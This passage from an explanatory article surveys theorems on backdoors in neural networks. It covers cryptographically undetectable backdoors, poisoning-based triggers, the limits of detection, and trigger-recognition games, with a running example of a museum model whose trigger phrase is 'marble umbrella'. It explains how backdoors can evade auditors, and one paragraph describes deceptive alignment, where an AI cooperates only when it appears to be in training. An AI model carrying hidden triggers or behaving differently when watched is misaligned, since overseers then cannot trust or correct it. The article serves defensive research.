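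They also prove that a backdoor can be undetectable to an auditor who has all the weights and the training data, but only for two much narrower classes of model, both of them networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random. The proof for one class assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The proof for the other assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern involving only a few of the many variables in noisy data, a problem known as sparse PCA. If someone found a fast algorithm for one of these problems, the corresponding guarantee would no longer hold.

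In both cases the dishonest company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so provenance records are less reassuring. Even if the company revealed its random numbers, a bank that repeated the training with them would get the same backdoored network. The bank could prevent this by supplying the random numbers itself. That works if it is only renting computers, but it is much less help if the bank hired the company for its expertise and doesn't know what the training program should be.

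The bank might try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. A little further training does not reliably work, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can build a network that the usual kind of training leaves unchanged. The bank could also add random noise to each application several times and average the decisions. This protects against triggers that change the application by less than the noise does, but more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

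### Deeper networks and unlimited computing

Practical image classifiers have many layers, and nobody can write down the distribution of their trained weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the result about visible weights to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. If sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient algorithm that reads the weights can reliably separate the paper's backdoored models from a set of clean ones.

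The clean models in this theorem are copies of the original classifier with random noise added to some of the weights. The researchers prove that a noisy copy almost always gives the same answers as the original, provided the original is confident enough and the noise is small enough, so a detector that flagged the copy would be raising a false alarm. Comparing hashes would still distinguish the backdoored model from the original checkpoint, because the theorem only covers telling it apart from the noisy copies.

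The auditor's advantage is the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so a perfect detector would score 1. The theorem shows that this advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but not how quickly, so it gives no figure for a network of a particular size. In experiments on nine combinations of network and dataset, three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12.

A simpler test, measuring accuracy, might have exposed the backdoor in some of these networks. The backdoor reduced the accuracy of one type, ResNet-18, from 86.8% to 78.3% on a standard collection of small photographs, while the noise alone made no difference. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could have noticed the loss. The test would have been much less useful for the vision transformers, which lost less than 1.5 percentage points on each dataset.

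An auditor with unlimited computing power could defeat any guarantee that depends on a problem being hard. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result that holds even against this auditor. They bound the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks, which is the largest advantage that any test can have, however long it runs. If the first layer compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, the distance is at most about

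√(m / n),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses its input a hundredfold, the distance is about 0.1. An auditor who had to classify networks that were equally likely to be honest or backdoored would then be right at most about 55% of the time.

The theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a random compression that stays fixed during training. The remaining layers may stretch or shrink the differences between inputs only by a bounded factor. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital photograph.

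This backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a quite different one that produces almost the same output. It does not switch on a payload. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs efficiently. An auditor with unlimited time could find them by trying every input, but they would not show that the network has a backdoor, because networks of this kind without the backdoor contain them too.

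The owner's advantage over everyone else grows exponentially with the compression ratio. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a backdoor can be undetectable without giving its owner any such advantage. In the 2022 lattice-based result, someone without the key can efficiently find changes that mislead the classifier more effectively than the owner's changes do.

| Result | What the auditor has | Models covered | Tests that fail | Assumption behind undetectability |
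|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, queries only | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | All efficient tests | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, full access | Weights and training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | All efficient tests | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights | Pretrained image classifiers | All efficient tests, in the limit of wide layers | Sparse PCA is hard |
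| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks with a random first layer | All tests, apart from a small advantage | None |

### Backdoors planted through training data

The attackers in the last three rows of the table control the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. Many real attackers may control only some of the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that these attackers cannot plant a trigger rule that is easy for them to install but infeasible for a defender to learn.

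Let V be the rule that determines whether an input contains the trigger, with V(x) = 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Kaneko assumes that V affects training only through the labels of the examples, meaning which inputs come with the payload and which with a normal answer. The proof is short:

1. The attacker trains a model on labelled examples.
2. The attack succeeds if the model produces the payload on new inputs where V(x) = 1, and rarely on others.
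3. Such a model can classify new inputs by whether they contain the trigger, so the training procedure is a method of learning V from examples.
4. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn V as well as the attacker's model did.

If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of inputs with the trigger and goes off on a share ε₀ of the others, the share of all inputs that the defender's copy misclassifies is at most

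ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0].

Suppose the closure backdoor fails to activate on 3% of questions containing "marble umbrella" and activates on 0.1% of others. A defender who retrained the backdoor from similar examples could expect to recognise the trigger with about the same error rates. It also follows that if no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, no efficient attacker can install it by poisoning.

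Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs and two kinds of secret rule. Under the first kind, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was high. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. The second kind combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The attacker's and defender's models both stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance, although the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples. Both kinds of rule used a secret key, yet the defender's models learned the first kind about as well as the attacker's, so secrecy alone did not protect the attacker.

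The requirement that the defender have labelled examples is hard to meet. The museum knows of no questions that produce a false closure notice, and if the trigger were a fixed phrase, one or two such questions would be enough to reveal it. The theorem matters more for a trigger such as a writing style, because an attacker can produce endless new examples and blocking the known ones achieves little. Kaneko adapted three published attacks whose triggers were sentence structures, styles or statistical patterns of words, and the defender learned each rule about as well as the attacker's model did.

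A defender can sometimes generate the examples. Kaneko used PICCOLO, one of the trigger inversion methods from TrojAI, to suggest likely triggers and labelled them by running the backdoored model. This worked for rules that required up to eight strings to appear together, although the defender usually needed more examples than with perfect labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed. The search also started from the exact payload, which an auditor might not know.

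The theorem is consistent with the undetectability results because it assumes a different attacker and gives the defender a different task. Kaneko explicitly excludes attackers who write the rule into the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko's theorem is about whether someone with examples of the trigger can reconstruct the rule, while the other theorems are about whether someone without the key can tell that a backdoor exists. A rare phrase, for instance, is easy to learn from examples but very hard to find without them. Khilar, whose weight analysis found triggers in fine-tuned models, also attributes that success to the attackers poisoning data instead of constructing the weights.

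The museum can't tell which kind of attacker it faces. Its contractor controlled the whole process and could have altered the weights directly. Kaneko's theorem is more relevant to an honest developer whose training data a stranger has poisoned.

Even for poisoned data, no single detector works against every attack. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) considers a detector that is given the entire training set and the exact distribution of clean data, but no information about the attack. The paper proves that if there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing.

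If the number of possible examples is finite, say |X|, then a detector can keep its error probability down to α against every attack only if the number of training examples, N, is at least roughly

√(β · |X| · ln(1 / 2α)),

where β is the largest permitted overlap between clean and poisoned data. Pichler and colleagues calculate this minimum for an error probability of 10% and an overlap of 0.1%. For MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, it is about 10⁹⁴² training images. The real collection has 60,000. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is only in the tens.

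They also prove that detection is possible when the range of examples is small enough. If there are ten possible examples, a tenth of the training set is poisoned and the overlap is at most half, about 106,000 training examples are enough to guarantee an error probability below 10%.

The impossibility result covers the worst case, in which the attack suits the detector's weaknesses, so it does not rule out a detector for a particular family of attacks. BAIT, for example, assumes that the payload is a fixed reply, and Microsoft's scanner looks for a fixed trigger. Pichler and colleagues conclude that every successful detector must make some such assumption, and they criticise most published defences for not reporting false positives on clean models. Their result is compatible with Kaneko's because labelled triggers would give the detector the information about the attack that it otherwise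 lacks.

### Recognising the trigger when someone uses it

If an auditor can't find a backdoor in advance, a monitor may still be able to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible by means of a game. Both sides agree on a class of functions that answer yes or no, and then:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function *f* from the class.
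2. A random draw from the distribution selects the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from *f* at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must decide which.

A class is defendable with a given confidence if some strategy wins at least that often against every attacker.

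The answer depends on how complex the class is, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that call a ticket expensive if it costs more than some threshold can label a single price either way. But no such rule can call the lower of two prices expensive and the higher one cheap, so the VC dimension of this class is 1. A class with a high VC dimension contains functions with all sorts of isolated exceptions, including backdoors.

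For a class with VC dimension *d* and a defender with unlimited computing power, the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The proof implies that the defender can keep the probability of losing below about 15·d·ε. If *d* is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, that is 15 × 100 × 0.000001, or 0.15%. If *d* is 10,000, it is 15%. If *d* is a million, the formula gives 15, which is no guarantee at all.

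The defender can win by predicting what the honest function would have answered. If the backdoor changes the function's answer on one input in a million, the defender collects about 200,000 random inputs with the suspect function's answers. This sample has at most about a 20% chance of including an input whose answer was changed. The defender learns a new function from the sample, uses it to predict the answer to the input in question, and repeats the process many times with new samples. If most predictions differ from the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects the input.

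Christiano and colleagues also ask what an efficient defender can do, because learning the best prediction can take impossibly long. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class, an efficient defender can protect the class. But no efficient defender can protect the class of all reasonably small logic circuits if one-way functions and an efficient form of indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Such obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that do the same thing. An attacker could use it to hide an exception for the trigger.

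Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and its inputs are random strings of bits. A random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf that is 20 or more questions deep. But if a backdoor affects fewer than one input in a trillion, its trigger will almost always reach a leaf at least that deep. To detect the trigger, the defender only has to run the tree once on the input and count the questions.

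All these guarantees require the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the honest and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was the original. The museum's contractor chose "marble umbrella", so the theorem does not cover the museum's case, although a similar defence might still work in practice.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. Nobody chooses a random trigger in that case. The researchers are dissatisfied with defences that rely on learning, since a similar learning process would have caused the problem. They have more hope for defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, such as counting the questions a decision tree uses, but they have few examples.

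### What remains open for large language models

The result about queries is the easiest to apply to language models. A company that offers a model over the internet can also run a program that checks each message for a valid digital signature. If one-way functions exist, customers who see only the replies cannot rule out a backdoor of this kind, however many questions they ask.

The theorems about visible weights don't cover ordinary language models, which have far more than one hidden layer, learn their first layer instead of leaving it random, and are not image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Kalavasis and colleagues that does extend to language models. The construction uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still far too inefficient to be practical, and even the models without a backdoor in this scheme have to contain scrambled circuits. An auditor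 who found such a circuit in an ordinary model would have good reason to be suspicious.

Kaneko also discusses 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. They aimed to make the backdoor impossible to activate without the secret. This is a weaker property than undetectability, because an auditor might still notice that the weights were odd. But it would defeat trigger inversion, because no search could feasibly find the trigger.

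The positive results are no easier to apply. A network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights. If the museum's model had a VC dimension of a billion, the defence that Christiano and colleagues describe would be guaranteed to beat guessing only against backdoors that affect fewer than about one input in 30 billion. Kaneko's theorem applies to large language models, but only once the defender has examples of the trigger.

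None of these theorems settles whether an efficient auditor can find the backdoors that attackers typically plant by fine-tuning, given an ordinary language model's weights but no examples of the trigger. Knowing more about how the model was made might help. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who had the original key used to build even their obfuscated backdoor could easily detect it, and they suggest studying defenders who can see more of the training process.
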